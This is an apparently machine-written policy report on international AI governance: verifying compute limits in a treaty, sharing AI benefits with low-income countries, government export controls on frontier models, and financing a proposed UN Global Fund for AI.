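Huang also mentions the International Space Station, where each partner keeps legal control of its own modules and agrees not to sue the others for damage. Keeping control of their own data centres might reassure the United States and China. The agreement not to sue would work less well for AI, because an accident could hurt people in countries that had no part in the project. Those countries would need a separate right to compensation.

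### How inspectors could check a limit on training

A high limit on computation is much easier to check than a low one. An H100 can perform about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days. A 90-day run of 10²⁶ operations would therefore need about 32,000 of these chips and 45 megawatts of power, enough for a small town. Satellite images and electricity records should reveal a site of that size. A run of 10²⁴ operations would need about 320 chips and less than half a megawatt, which a state could hide in an office building. Newer chips would need even less space and power.

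Inspectors would have four main ways to gather evidence, and each has different gaps.

| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Chips that disappear or change owner | Smuggled chips, chips sold before the register began, and what any chip is doing |
| Data-centre inspection | Large undeclared sites; more chips or faster connections than the owner declared | Small sites, and training spread over many of them |
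| Reports of training runs | Declared runs that exceed the limit or don't match a site's records | Runs that nobody declares |
| Whistleblowers | Secret projects, false reports and forbidden research | Projects with few, loyal or frightened staff |

A chip register would start at the factory, which is practical because so few companies make advanced chips. Each chip would get a serial number, and its owner would report where it was and when it changed hands. Inspectors could then check a random sample of chips. If an owner had secretly moved 100 chips out of a declared 10,000, a random check of 300 would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. But the register would show only where chips are, so inspectors would still need to find out what the chips were computing.

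Reports of training runs could fill part of that gap. A developer would declare the size of each run and save copies of the model during training. Inspectors could then repeat a short stretch of the training and check that it turned one saved copy into the next. They could also compare the total computing time with the site's power records to see whether some chips had been used for something else. Current training methods make this harder, because a model in training spends much of its time attempting tasks, which looks much like ordinary use by customers.

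Inspections create a security risk because a rival's inspector could steal a model or learn how to build a better one. The parties could use inspectors from third countries, keep them away from the model, and have them run checks on sealed computers that return only a pass or a fail. Both sides would have to trust those computers, and engineers have not yet shown that such a system works between governments that expect each other to cheat.

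Whistleblowers can reveal things that technical monitoring can't detect, such as a manager's order to split a training run into pieces that each fall below the limit. Employees would need a safe place to report, preferably outside their own country, and protection from prosecution for revealing secrets. A treaty can require both, but an authoritarian government could still punish an employee's family.

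Several imperfect verification methods together are more likely to expose a secret project than any one of them alone. Suppose a chip register has a 30% chance of exposing it, inspections 40% and whistleblowers 20%. If the methods fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 66% (1 − 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8). They probably don't fail independently, because a government that builds a hidden site with smuggled chips will also choose its staff carefully. The true figure would be lower, perhaps much lower against a determined state.

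### How better algorithms weaken a compute limit

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that continued, then two years after the treaty began, developers could stay within the 10²⁴ limit and train a model that would have needed eight times as much computing power at the start. After four years, the factor would be 64.

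The parties could keep lowering the limit to compensate, but this would make compliance harder to check. A 90-day run at the original limit takes about 320 H100s. At an eighth of the limit it takes 40, and at a sixty-fourth it takes five, fewer than many university departments own. Inspectors would then have to search ordinary offices for small groups of chips. MIRI therefore also wants to restrict research into more efficient training. But research is much harder to monitor than hardware, and the restrictions would also cover work that makes harmless AI cheaper.

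A limit on operations also misses improvements made after training. A model may perform much better when given more time on each problem or connected to useful tools. Developers can also train a small model on a larger one's answers, which transfers some of the larger model's abilities at low cost. A treaty could use computing power to decide which models evaluators must examine, and then apply restrictions according to what the models can do. This would catch a larger number of dangerous models than a limit on computing power alone, but governments would have to rely on imperfect tests.

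A compute limit therefore works best for a few years. That may be worthwhile if researchers use the time to make AI safer or develop better verification methods. A fixed limit could not prevent superintelligence permanently, even if a treaty claimed that it would.

### Feasibility, rivalry and power

Sceptics doubt that anyone could enforce a limit on a technology that so many people want. Software spreads easily, and one successful violation could ruin the treaty. Supporters reply that the treaty doesn't have to control all software, because the largest training runs still need rare chips and a lot of electricity. They are right about limits near today's frontier. Their argument is weaker for a limit of 10²⁴ operations, weakens further each year as algorithms improve, and doesn't apply to models that are already public.

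A harder objection is that the United States and China both see AI as a source of military and economic strength, and each would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Supporters point out that hostile governments have accepted intrusive inspections before. Under a treaty signed in 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of breaking it. But missiles are easier to count than training runs, and both sides had plenty of other nuclear weapons, so neither risked much by giving these up.

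Rivalry can also give both governments a reason to sign a treaty on training. Winning the race would be worth much less to them if both came to believe that neither could control a more capable system. Anthropic's conditional offer to pause suggests that at least one leading company would accept such a treaty. Neither government has yet said that it holds this view, and the treaty has little chance unless both do.

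Some critics fear that a treaty would do more harm than the technology. An agency with access to every large data centre would hold valuable secrets, and whoever controlled it could favour some countries or companies over others. Limits on training could also let the companies with the best models keep them while forbidding a new developer in Nigeria or Brazil to catch up. Developing countries know this problem from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five states keep nuclear weapons for the time being and forbids them to every other member.

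Supporters can answer that power over AI is already concentrated in companies that most countries cannot influence. An agency would at least give those countries a vote, and a treaty could offer them benefits in return for joining. Drafters could also reduce the danger by requiring the agency to publish its decisions, letting states challenge them before independent judges, and making the limits expire after five years unless the parties renew them. These safeguards would suit an inspection agency that trains no models. They would give much less protection against a laboratory with a monopoly on the most capable AI, because a government or faction that seized the laboratory might be strong enough to ignore the judges.

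## Deciding what to share and on what conditions

Under a treaty that limits AI training, most countries would be giving up a technology they don't yet have, so the drafters would probably need to offer them something in return. Some governments also want to share AI's gains without a treaty. Either way, governments have to decide what to share, with whom, and when the giver may take it back. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) groups what could be shared into resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and money. Later that year, *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2025) warned that AI development could exclude billions of people and that AI governance had no systematic way to deal with this.

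### What there is to share

| | Cost to the giver | Value to a low-income country | Security risk | Can the giver withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of a model | Running costs and some lost sales | High where people are online | Moderate, because the provider can filter requests | Yes, within hours |
| Open weights | Loss of exclusive control | High for users with chips and engineers | High if the model is dangerous | No |
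| Compute | High, because chips are scarce | High for researchers and local firms | Moderate to high | Cloud time, yes; delivered chips, hardly |
| Part of profits | Possibly very large | High, because money can buy anything | Low | Future payments only |
| Skills | Low to moderate | Lasting, if trained people stay | Low for most skills | No |
| A say in decisions | Little money, some control | Depends on the powers that come with it | Low, though it may slow urgent decisions | Hard, if a treaty grants it |

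The quickest option is to give people access to a model. The company keeps the model on its own servers, where it can block dangerous requests and close accounts, and users reach it through an app or an API (which lets other software send requests to the model). Price can still be an obstacle. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, or $240 a year, which was at least a fifth of average annual income in low-income countries. A company could charge less in those countries, as Netflix and Microsoft do, although some customers elsewhere would disguise their location to get the lower price. OpenAI has since introduced a cheaper plan, starting in India.

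A country that downloads an open-weight model can run it without anyone's permission, adapt it to local languages and keep patients' records within its borders. It still has to pay for chips and engineers. But the developer can't recall the model if someone later finds that it helps with biological weapons, and users can remove its safeguards.

Compute is more flexible than a finished model because people can use it to train, adapt or run whatever they choose. Donors can control cloud time fairly well, since the provider can check whether a customer seems to be training a high-risk model. Dennis and colleagues suggest that several states could pool computers, as they do for physics at CERN, and give developers in poorer countries time on them. But they warn that compute and other AI resources depend on each other. For example, a university given free chips would gain very little if it had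 no engineers to use them.

A provider cannot withdraw skills once people have learned them, but those people may leave the country. Only about a fifth of the AI researchers who trained in India were reported to have stayed there in 2022. Training programmes therefore need local jobs for their graduates. Microsoft and G42 planned an innovation lab in Nairobi, as part of a $1 billion initiative in Kenya, to support local firms that could provide some of these jobs.

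Those who give others a say in decisions give up control more than money. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that Guterres told a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November 2026 that 111 of the countries at the Geneva Dialogue had never before taken part in a discussion on AI. That is about two-thirds of the 163 delegations. Speaking in a meeting is worth much less than a vote on when a company or government may suspend access.

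### The Windfall Clause

Money is the most useful thing to receive, because a government can spend it on nurses if it needs nurses more than AI. But companies have little reason to hand over profits they have already made. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies promise in advance to donate a significant part of any extremely large profits. The threshold could be a percentage of the world's economic output.

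Suppose a company promises 20% of any annual profit above 1% of world output. World output is roughly $120 trillion, so the company would owe nothing until it made $1.2 trillion in a year, several times what any company has ever made. On a profit of $1.5 trillion it would owe $60 billion. If its directors think there is a 1% chance of earning that much in a particular year, the promise costs the company about $600 million on average for that year. The company gets goodwill from governments and staff immediately.

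One criticism is that a company that makes a promise because it looks cheap may break it once it becomes expensive. Directors have a legal duty to their shareholders. They can defend a cheap promise as good publicity, but Dennis and colleagues note that publicity might not justify a very large payment. They think companies would be more likely to pay if the promise were legally binding from the start. Even then, a company could stay below the threshold by spending its profits on expansion or moving them to another firm.

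OpenAI's history gives some support to this criticism. The company originally capped its investors' returns, with anything above the cap going to a non-profit. Dennis and colleagues cite reports that OpenAI planned to drop the cap to attract investors, which it did later in 2025. The non-profit received a large shareholding instead, so it may still benefit from very high profits.

The Clause could also take effect too late. AI could eliminate call-centre jobs in the Philippines long before any company made $1.2 trillion in a year, and until then companies would pay nothing under the Clause. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) places the Clause in a wider setting, in which existing inequalities and the rivalry between the United States and China strongly influence who benefits from AI. Even a very large donation would leave the same companies in control of the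 technology.

### How the reason for sharing changes the design

Dennis and colleagues describe three motives for sharing: economic growth in poorer countries, those countries' ability to make their own choices about technology, and the interests of the states that lead in AI. The first two are mostly about fairness. The third includes keeping relations with rival states stable and getting other states to accept safety rules, two aims that need different sharing arrangements.

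**Fairness.** *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives a simple version of the fairness argument, that everyone should share the benefits of AI because everyone bears some of the risk. A farmer in Niger bears that risk whatever treaties her government has signed. Benefits shared for this reason should therefore be allocated by need or population, come with few political conditions and be hard to withdraw. Money and skills suit these terms best, as would the proposed Global Fund for AI.

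*Stability.* A state that fears falling permanently behind may take dangerous risks to catch up. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes a Frontier AI Collaborative, which would develop or acquire advanced AI and distribute it. This is partly meant to help underserved groups, but the paper also suggests, more speculatively, that it could reduce instability between competing states. For stability, the most important recipients are powerful states close to the frontier, few of which are poor.

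A leading state can make a race more likely by sharing things that help a lagging state win. Suppose the lagging state has a 10% chance of winning a prize worth 100, and racing costs it 8. Its average gain from racing is 2, so a guaranteed share worth 5 should persuade it to stay out. But if the leading state shares chips and training methods that raise that chance to 30%, the average gain rises to 22, and a share worth 5 is no longer enough. Dennis and colleagues cite research with a similar warning. It is safer to share money, finished products or information that protects both sides. The United States, for example, already gives China data on objects in space so that their satellites don't collide.

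If sharing is meant to persuade states to accept safety rules, members must be able to withhold the benefits from outsiders. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) discusses a scheme in which a state could get a safety certificate only if it restricted trade in AI products with uncertified states. Access to models and cloud compute suits such a scheme because members can cut it off, but open weights don't because outsiders can download them too.

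The poorest countries gain the least when benefits are shared for this reason. A state with no prospect of training a frontier model gives up little by promising not to, so others have little reason to share benefits with it in return. It could still offer other commitments, such as refusing to host secret data centres or reporting incidents quickly.

Customers can also set conditions for suppliers. In a message to the Barbados summit, President Macron said agreeing to the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security should be a condition for access to markets. By then 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Call. Barbados is too small a market to enforce such a condition alone, but a large group of countries might be able to.

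Governments also share AI to win customers and allies. Between January 2020 and September 2023, the US Export-Import Bank authorised nearly $8 million to help other countries buy American AI. This is fine if the product is useful, but the buyer should expect the terms to change when the seller's interests change.

### How governments cut off access

In June 2026 a US government order ended access to a frontier model within hours. Anthropic had released two versions of the model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of trusted partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company was ordered on the evening of 12 June to suspend access for all foreign nationals, wherever they were. The order was an export control, a rule that limits what companies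 may supply to foreigners. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find flaws in software. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including one from a Chinese competitor, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but it also trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases.

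Access to Mythos 5 returned first, for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them (Axios, 2026, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*). Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day. Anthropic promised the government early access to future models and quick warnings about misuse. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed (Cybersecurity News, 2026).

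An order like this affects many people who have never dealt with the company. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, such controls can also cover tools and AI agents that send requests to a restricted model. A Kenyan company that had built a diagnostic app on Fable 5 would have had to switch models or shut the app down. The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

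Governments can restrict compute too. Since 19 November 2026 a US rule has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule is aimed at China, but a shared data centre in Africa might also need a US licence for its chips if it covered its costs by renting spare capacity to a Chinese company.

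On 16 October 2026, China proposed its own controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would restrict deploying certain models overseas, but not using them through websites, apps or APIs. It would also exempt technology that is already public. A foreign ministry of health could therefore keep using a restricted Chinese model online but might not be able to install its own copy. The American order of June 2026, by contrast, blocked online use.

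### What "locked-in access" would require

*From AI to 'killer robots'*, a UN News article by Johnson, lists "locked-in access" to AI for developing countries among Guterres's priorities at the Geneva Dialogue. The phrase is Johnson's and doesn't appear in Guterres's speech. The article also misreports half a trillion dollars of private investment as $500 trillion, so it isn't a reliable source for details. In the speech, *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, Guterres asked for support to build skills, data and affordable computing power everywhere. He warned that the AI divide could become a "sovereignty gap", but he didn't propose guaranteed access to any company's models.

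The phrase still describes something that developing countries lack. Access is locked in only if the supplier can't end it at will. That requires a fixed period, a short list of reasons for suspension, a quick independent review and a substitute in the meantime. A company can't promise all this alone. If Anthropic had guaranteed a foreign hospital access to Fable 5, it would still have had to obey the order of 12 June. The supplier's government therefore has to join the guarantee.

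The buyer also needs to be able to stop using a model. At the Barbados summit, Prime Minister Mia Mottley agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a company's models in an emergency. "It has to be a condition of the sale," she said. This is compatible with a guarantee of continued supply, which can require the supplier to keep providing the model without requiring the buyer to keep using it.

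### Two treaties that trade benefits

People who want countries to accept limits on AI in return for benefits often cite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under Article IV, members that forgo nuclear weapons keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and members that can help them should do so. Under Article VI, members also promise to negotiate towards disarmament. The IAEA delivers some of the peaceful benefits through its technical cooperation programme, which helps countries with tasks such as treating cancer with radiation and controlling insect pests.

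The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has nearly universal membership, and only nine states have nuclear weapons, but technical cooperation probably explains little of this. The International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) main fund for technical cooperation is worth roughly €100 million a year and serves about 150 countries and territories. That is less than €1 million each on average, too little to persuade a government to give up a weapon it badly wanted. Alliances, pressure from the great powers and the knowledge that neighbours had also promised not to build nuclear weapons probably mattered more. Nor does the help strictly depend on making that promise, since Pakistan receives it as an IAEA member although it has never joined the treaty.

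A similar bargain on AI would therefore need to offer larger benefits, or ask for restraint that states already wanted for other reasons. It would also need a better way to address the kind of resentment directed at the five recognised nuclear powers, which still have their weapons more than 50 years after the Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force.

The World Health Organization's Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted in May 2025, is based on a different exchange. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic data of dangerous pathogens, which manufacturers need to develop vaccines. In return, under Article 12, participating manufacturers would aim to give the WHO access to 20% of their production of vaccines, treatments and tests during a pandemic emergency. They would donate at least 10% of their production and reserve the rest of the 20% for the WHO to buy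 at affordable prices.

These percentages are still only planned. The agreement can't open for signature until the Assembly adopts an annex on how the exchange will work, which states aimed to finish by May 2026. It then needs 60 ratifications to enter into force. Manufacturers would also have to sign contracts with the WHO, and the United States, home to several of the largest manufacturers, has left the organisation.

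The exchange has an important advantage over the nuclear bargain because poor countries have something that rich ones need. A dangerous virus may appear first in a country with no vaccine industry. AI developers need low-income countries less, although they could use tests in local languages and prompt reports of incidents. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* makes a similar point about the Nagoya Protocol, which it describes, crudely, as payment for genetic resources.

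A percentage also keeps its value as technology changes. If AI companies reserved 2% of their computing capacity for low-income countries, the amount would grow with the industry, whereas a donated model would soon be out of date. But a share helps only if governments allow it to be exported. In 2021 India restricted vaccine exports during its own outbreak, and COVAX, the international scheme that supplied poorer countries, lost many of the doses it expected. A manufacturer's promise was of no use then, just as a promise from Anthropic would have been of no use in June 2026.

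### Do conditions entrench inequality?

Critics of conditional sharing fear that it will make poor countries dependent on leading states, which will then exploit that dependence. Dennis and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. A leading state could restrict a technology that the market would otherwise have spread, then offer to relax the restriction in exchange for political concessions. Or it could supply a model on generous terms, wait until hospitals and tax offices relied on it, and then threaten to switch it off. Conditions can also stop a country from developing its own industry. For example, some technology transfers under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism included intellectual property clauses that made it hard for recipients to adapt green technology to local needs.

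One reply is that a country without access is unequal too, and can refuse an offer it doesn't like. This is persuasive when other suppliers exist, but much weaker when two governments control most of the supply and the country's competitors have already accepted. A better reply is that conditions differ in whom they protect. A rule against using a model to make weapons protects everyone, and the supplier can apply the same rule at home, while a requirement to buy only one company's cloud services mainly protects that company. Recipients should therefore accept conditions about misuse, resist conditions about trade or foreign policy, and help write both kinds.

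### Does sharing spread dangerous capabilities?

India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. People who oppose sharing advanced AI fear similar misuse, because more people would be able to plan cyberattacks or design pathogens. Poor countries might suffer most, since they have fewer resources to respond. Having more developers at the frontier could also increase the pressure to skip safety tests.

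These are good reasons to be careful with open weights and with large amounts of unmonitored compute, but not to withhold everything. Training nurses or paying for internet connections creates almost no such risk. Software that only reads X-rays is much safer to share than a general-purpose model. For general models, a company can offer structured access, in which it keeps the weights, limits how far customers can modify the model, and monitors use. Giving a clinic in Malawi this kind of access is no more dangerous than giving it to one in Ohio.

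The opposite objection is that sharing is unnecessary because markets already spread AI. Prices for a given level of ability have fallen quickly, and by early 2025 people in over 150 countries had downloaded Meta's Llama models. Free versions of the leading chatbots were available in most of the world, though not in Syria or North Korea. This is a strong argument against paying for what people will soon get anyway. But the market doesn't guarantee that a service will continue, and most individual customers are too small to negotiate such a guarantee.

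### Terms for a health ministry

Suppose a low-income country of 20 million people has 10,000 health workers, and each wants to consult a frontier model for 20 patients a day, 250 days a year. That makes 50 million consultations a year. If each uses 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, the country needs 100 billion input tokens and 25 billion output tokens. At the early 2025 prices for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, this would cost $675,000 a year, or about 3 cents per inhabitant.

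A newer model that reasons at length might cost ten times as much, or 34 cents per inhabitant. Governments of low-income countries typically spend around $10 per person a year on health, so this would take more than 3% of that health budget. The ministry would have to decide whether the model improves care enough to justify the cost, part of which donors could pay.

The agreement needs three parties: the ministry, the company and the company's home government. Its main terms might read:

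> For five years, the company will supply up to 60 million consultations a year at a fixed price, using a model released no more than 12 months before the best one it sells to the public. The home government licenses this service in advance for the whole period. The company or the home government may suspend the service at once, but only if someone is using the ministry's accounts to cause serious harm or a newly discovered flaw makes the model dangerous. They must restore the service within 14 days unless an independent panel, which the ministry and the home government choose together, finds that the danger continues. During a suspension, the company will supply its best unaffected model free of charge. The ministry may stop using the model at any time. It will record which staff use it, report serious misuse within 72 hours and not resell access.

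The ministry should also keep a tested open-weight model on servers in its own country, in case the home government blocks all of the company's models at once. China's draft controls would exempt models that are already public, so the ministry could choose from Chinese models as well as others.

The June 2026 suspension shows how these terms would work in practice. The order arrived on a Friday evening, and Fable 5 returned on a Wednesday, 12 working days later. At 200,000 consultations a day, the ministry would have lost access for 2.4 million consultations. The 14-day limit would have restored the service on 26 June, saving the last two working days, or 400,000 consultations. An older Anthropic model, which the order didn't affect, could have handled the other 2 million. In a short interruption like this one, the older model would therefore cover five times as many consultations as the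 14-day limit would save. The limit would matter more in a suspension lasting months, because the older model would fall further behind.

The home government is most likely to object. Washington might refuse to let a panel judge a question of national security, or sign and then ignore the panel's decision. The ministry could offer to keep the panel's findings confidential, or accept a limit longer than 14 days. It should not give up the substitute model, which costs the company little and doesn't require Washington to admit a mistake.

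If the agreement were part of a safety treaty, other members might want to end the service when the country broke the treaty's rules. The ministry could accept this if the service continued for another 12 months, so that patients would not lose it suddenly because of a decision by a different part of their government.

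## Raising and distributing the money

A health ministry with guaranteed access to an AI model still needs engineers, reliable electricity and data in its patients' languages. Most low-income countries will want help paying for these. The main proposal for raising the money is the Global Fund for AI, which still doesn't exist as of December 2026. UN Secretary-General Guterres described how it might work in *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (A/79/966, 2025).

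### How the fund would work

Guterres suggested starting with $1 billion to $3 billion. The money would go first to countries with almost no AI capacity, most of which are least developed countries, landlocked developing countries or small island states. He wants each to have a "minimum irreducible" capacity of some skills, compute, data and usable models, a national AI strategy, and links with other countries. He expects this minimum to be similar in scale everywhere at first but doesn't estimate its cost.

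A steering committee of donors, recipients' representatives, UN agencies and others would guide the fund's operations. Independent technical panels would assess proposals, and an advisory group would give smaller donors and civil society some input. Guterres doesn't specify how the committee's seats would be divided or what majority a decision would need, which should matter more to recipients than any other part of the design. They could ask for the same rules as the Multilateral Fund, which helps developing countries comply with the Montreal Protocol. Its executive committee has seven members from richer countries and seven from developing ones. If they can't reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes and a majority of each group, so neither side can spend the money over the other's objections.

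The fund could pay by results, giving a country part of its grant only after it reaches agreed targets. A country might receive $4 million to start, $4 million when its AI centre has trained 500 people, and $4 million when two public services are using what those people built. Guterres took this idea from the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. The Global Fund can count people on HIV treatment, which is close to what its donors care about, but AI has no equally obvious unit. A government could meet a target to adopt a national AI strategy by hiring a consultant to write one. That target would still be tempting to set, because 84% of the least developed countries had no such strategy in 2024. The number of clinics still using a tool after a year would be better evidence, although a government with no cash might struggle to wait that long for its next payment.

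Guterres wants contributions and decisions to be public, with a yearly report on results, but he proposes that the fund report its spending only in aggregate. The fund should publish every grant, because unless the published decisions included amounts, people in a recipient country couldn't find out how much their ministry had received.

Finally, the fund would close once it had met its goals. Guterres thinks two to four years would be enough to move a group of countries from almost no capacity to their first working projects. A deadline may attract donors who dislike open-ended commitments, but salaries and electricity bills will continue after the fund closes. Each grant should therefore include a plan for who will pay them.

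### What $11 million could buy

The UN counts 92 states as vulnerable because they belong to one or more of the three groups above. An equal split would give each state about $11 million from a $1 billion fund, or $33 million from a $3 billion fund. Spread over two to four years, that is $2.7 million to $16 million a year. The table shows one way to spend the smallest share over three years, using rough prices.

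| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Four servers with 32 advanced AI chips | $1.5 million |
| Building work, power, cooling and repairs | $1.5 million |
| 25 staff for a national AI centre, at $40,000 a year each | $3 million |
| Recordings and texts in local languages | $1.5 million |
| Short courses for 1,500 officials, teachers and nurses | $1.5 million |
| Cloud computing and use of commercial models | $1 million |
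| Overheads of the fund and UN agencies, at 8% | $0.9 million |
| **Total** | **$10.9 million** |

This would pay for a small team that could adapt existing models and advise the government, but it would not make the country a developer of frontier AI. If the chips were H100s, they would take about 250 years to train a model at California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Even $3 billion, the upper end of the range for the whole fund, is less than half the hardware cost of xAI's Colossus. After three years, the government would have to pay at least $1 million a year for the salaries.

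An equal split also ignores differences in population. A share of $11 million is about $1,000 for each person in Tuvalu and 8 cents for each person in Ethiopia. Equal shares are reasonable for a small computing centre, which costs about the same in both places, but not for training teachers. The fund probably wouldn't cover all 92 states, since Guterres wrote that it could support "a cohort of countries". If it chose 30, each would get between $33 million and $100 million, and the other 62 would have to wait.

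### Where the money could come from

Guterres expects voluntary contributions from governments and charitable foundations to provide most of the AI fund's core funding. Gifts suit the poorest countries because nobody has to repay them, but governments are giving less. International Health Policies' *IHP News 898* (2026) reports that official aid fell a record 23% in 2025, and that the UN's development agencies expect their revenue to have fallen 21% by 2027. A donor that gives $50 million to the AI fund may take it from aid for vaccines or schools.

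**A share of technology transactions.** A group of large technology platforms could donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of "relevant technology transactions", a phrase that Guterres doesn't define. To raise $1 billion a year, the companies would have to handle $10 trillion of transactions at the lower rate or $2 trillion at the higher one. To raise $3 billion, they would need $30 trillion or $6 trillion. People spend very roughly $6 trillion a year on online shopping worldwide, so raising $3 billion from it would require every online shop to pay the higher rate. If companies with a quarter of those sales took part, they would raise between $150 million and $750 million a year.

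Guterres thinks such small percentages would be "virtually imperceptible to customers or shareholders". Customers would hardly notice, since they would pay at most five cents more on a $100 purchase, but shareholders probably would, because many platforms keep only a small part of the money that passes through them. Suppose a payments company handles $1 trillion a year, keeps 1% of it as revenue and makes a profit of $2 billion. At the lower rate it would donate $100 million, or 5% of its profit. At the higher rate it would donate $500 million, or 25%, while competitors that stayed out gave nothing.

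The precedents that Guterres mentions are also mostly compulsory. Many governments make phone companies pay into funds that extend service to remote areas, and France and several other countries charge airline passengers to support Unitaid, a global health agency. In 2010 Unitaid backed a voluntary version, called MassiveGood, which invited travellers to add about $2 to a booking. It raised very little and closed within two years.

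Guterres also suggests small donations from cryptocurrency exchanges. These would rise and fall with the market, which makes them a poor source of money for salaries.

Bonds to fund AI benefit sharing would follow the model of vaccine bonds. Governments make legally binding pledges to pay over 10 to 20 years, and investors buy bonds backed by those pledges. Gavi, an alliance that supplies vaccines to poorer countries, gets the investors' money immediately, and the governments' payments later repay the investors. According to the United Nations report, this nearly doubled Gavi's funding over five years.

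Selling bonds backed by donors' pledges would let an AI fund spend the money sooner, but wouldn't increase the total. If donors pledged $100 million a year for ten years and investors wanted 4% interest, the fund could raise about $811 million today. The donors would still pay $1 billion in total, of which about $189 million would go on interest.

Spending early makes sense for vaccines because a child who dies of measles this year can't benefit from a dose bought eight years later. AI bonds seem a poor way to buy chips, although Guterres thinks they would particularly suit the data centres that house them. The chips could be obsolete after five years, and the donors would still be paying for them in the tenth. Fibre cables, power lines and university buildings last much longer.

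**Loans.** Development banks could lend alongside the fund's grants. A $10 million grant might lead a bank to lend another $30 million, but the country would have to repay the loan, and a national AI centre may never earn enough to cover it. Guterres accepts that the least prepared countries struggle to borrow from private investors, and expects them to rely at first on aid, philanthropy and their own taxes.

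**Debt relief.** A creditor could cancel part of a country's debt if the country spent an equivalent amount on AI. Guterres describes this as "immediate fiscal relief", which is true only if the required spending is smaller than the cancelled payments or comes later. A government that owes $10 million this year and must instead spend $10 million on AI has the same amount left for hospitals as before. It does get what the AI spending buys, and it may be able to pay in its own currency. But if the government could never have repaid the debt, the swap would require it to spend more than it otherwise would have.

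### From the proposal to December 2026

In the Global Digital Compact, governments asked only for a report on financing options, which the United Nations lists as completed. Governments have not taken the separate decision to set up the fund.

At the launch of the Global Dialogue in September 2025, Guterres promised to begin consulting governments and possible funders soon. He announced the target of $3 billion in New Delhi in February 2026 and described it in *Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony* as "less than one per cent of the annual revenue of a single tech company". That is true of the largest companies, such as Amazon and Apple, whose annual revenue is well over $300 billion.

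On 17 July 2026 Guterres said in Shanghai that he would soon present recommendations for the fund, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). Four months later, at the summit in Barbados, the fund was still only a proposal, allAfrica reported. As of early December he doesn't appear to have published the recommendations, and no government, company or foundation appears to have publicly pledged money. He leaves office at the end of the month, so his successor will have to decide whether to pursue the idea.

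Participants in Barbados also called for more investment in AI capacity in developing countries and proposed shared regional pools of AI chips, but Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) mentions no sums.

Work that needs less money has moved faster. By July 2026 more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres for a UN-supported network to share training and expertise. In September the UN launched a step-by-step method for writing national AI strategies, with Lesotho as the first country to use it, according to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies' *UN Digital Cooperation Day 2026*. The method is meant to produce strategies that include costs. If it works, it could provide a price for basic capacity, which Guterres's report lacks.

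Large donors are meanwhile setting up their own programmes. The Gates Foundation pledged $1 billion over two years for AI that helps with health, education, farming and local languages (Pollard, *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality*, 2026). In October, Anthropic promised 5% of its shares to a new public benefit fund, according to Reuters (*Anthropic's public benefit fund and how it compares*, 2026). *The Fine Print of AI Philanthropy* (Pillai) values the shares at $48 billion, 16 times the UN's target. There is no sign so far that either donor will give to the UN's fund.

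### What earlier funds have raised

| Fund | Who pays | Is payment compulsory? | Approximate total | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS fund | Mostly governments | No | Over $65 billion paid out since 2002 | $2.8 billion |
| Vaccine bonds | Governments, which repay investors | Only after a government has pledged | Over $8 billion since 2006 | $400 million |
| Unitaid's ticket charge | Airline passengers | Yes, where a government has adopted it | Over $2.5 billion since 2006 | $130 million |
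| Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund | Richer countries | Yes, under the treaty | Over $4 billion since 1991 | At least $110 million |
| Cali Fund | Companies that use genetic data | No | First payment of $1,000 in November 2025 | Too early to tell |

The totals aren't strictly comparable, since some are for money raised and others for money spent, but that can't explain such large differences. The largest fund by far is voluntary, so payments can reach billions without being compulsory.

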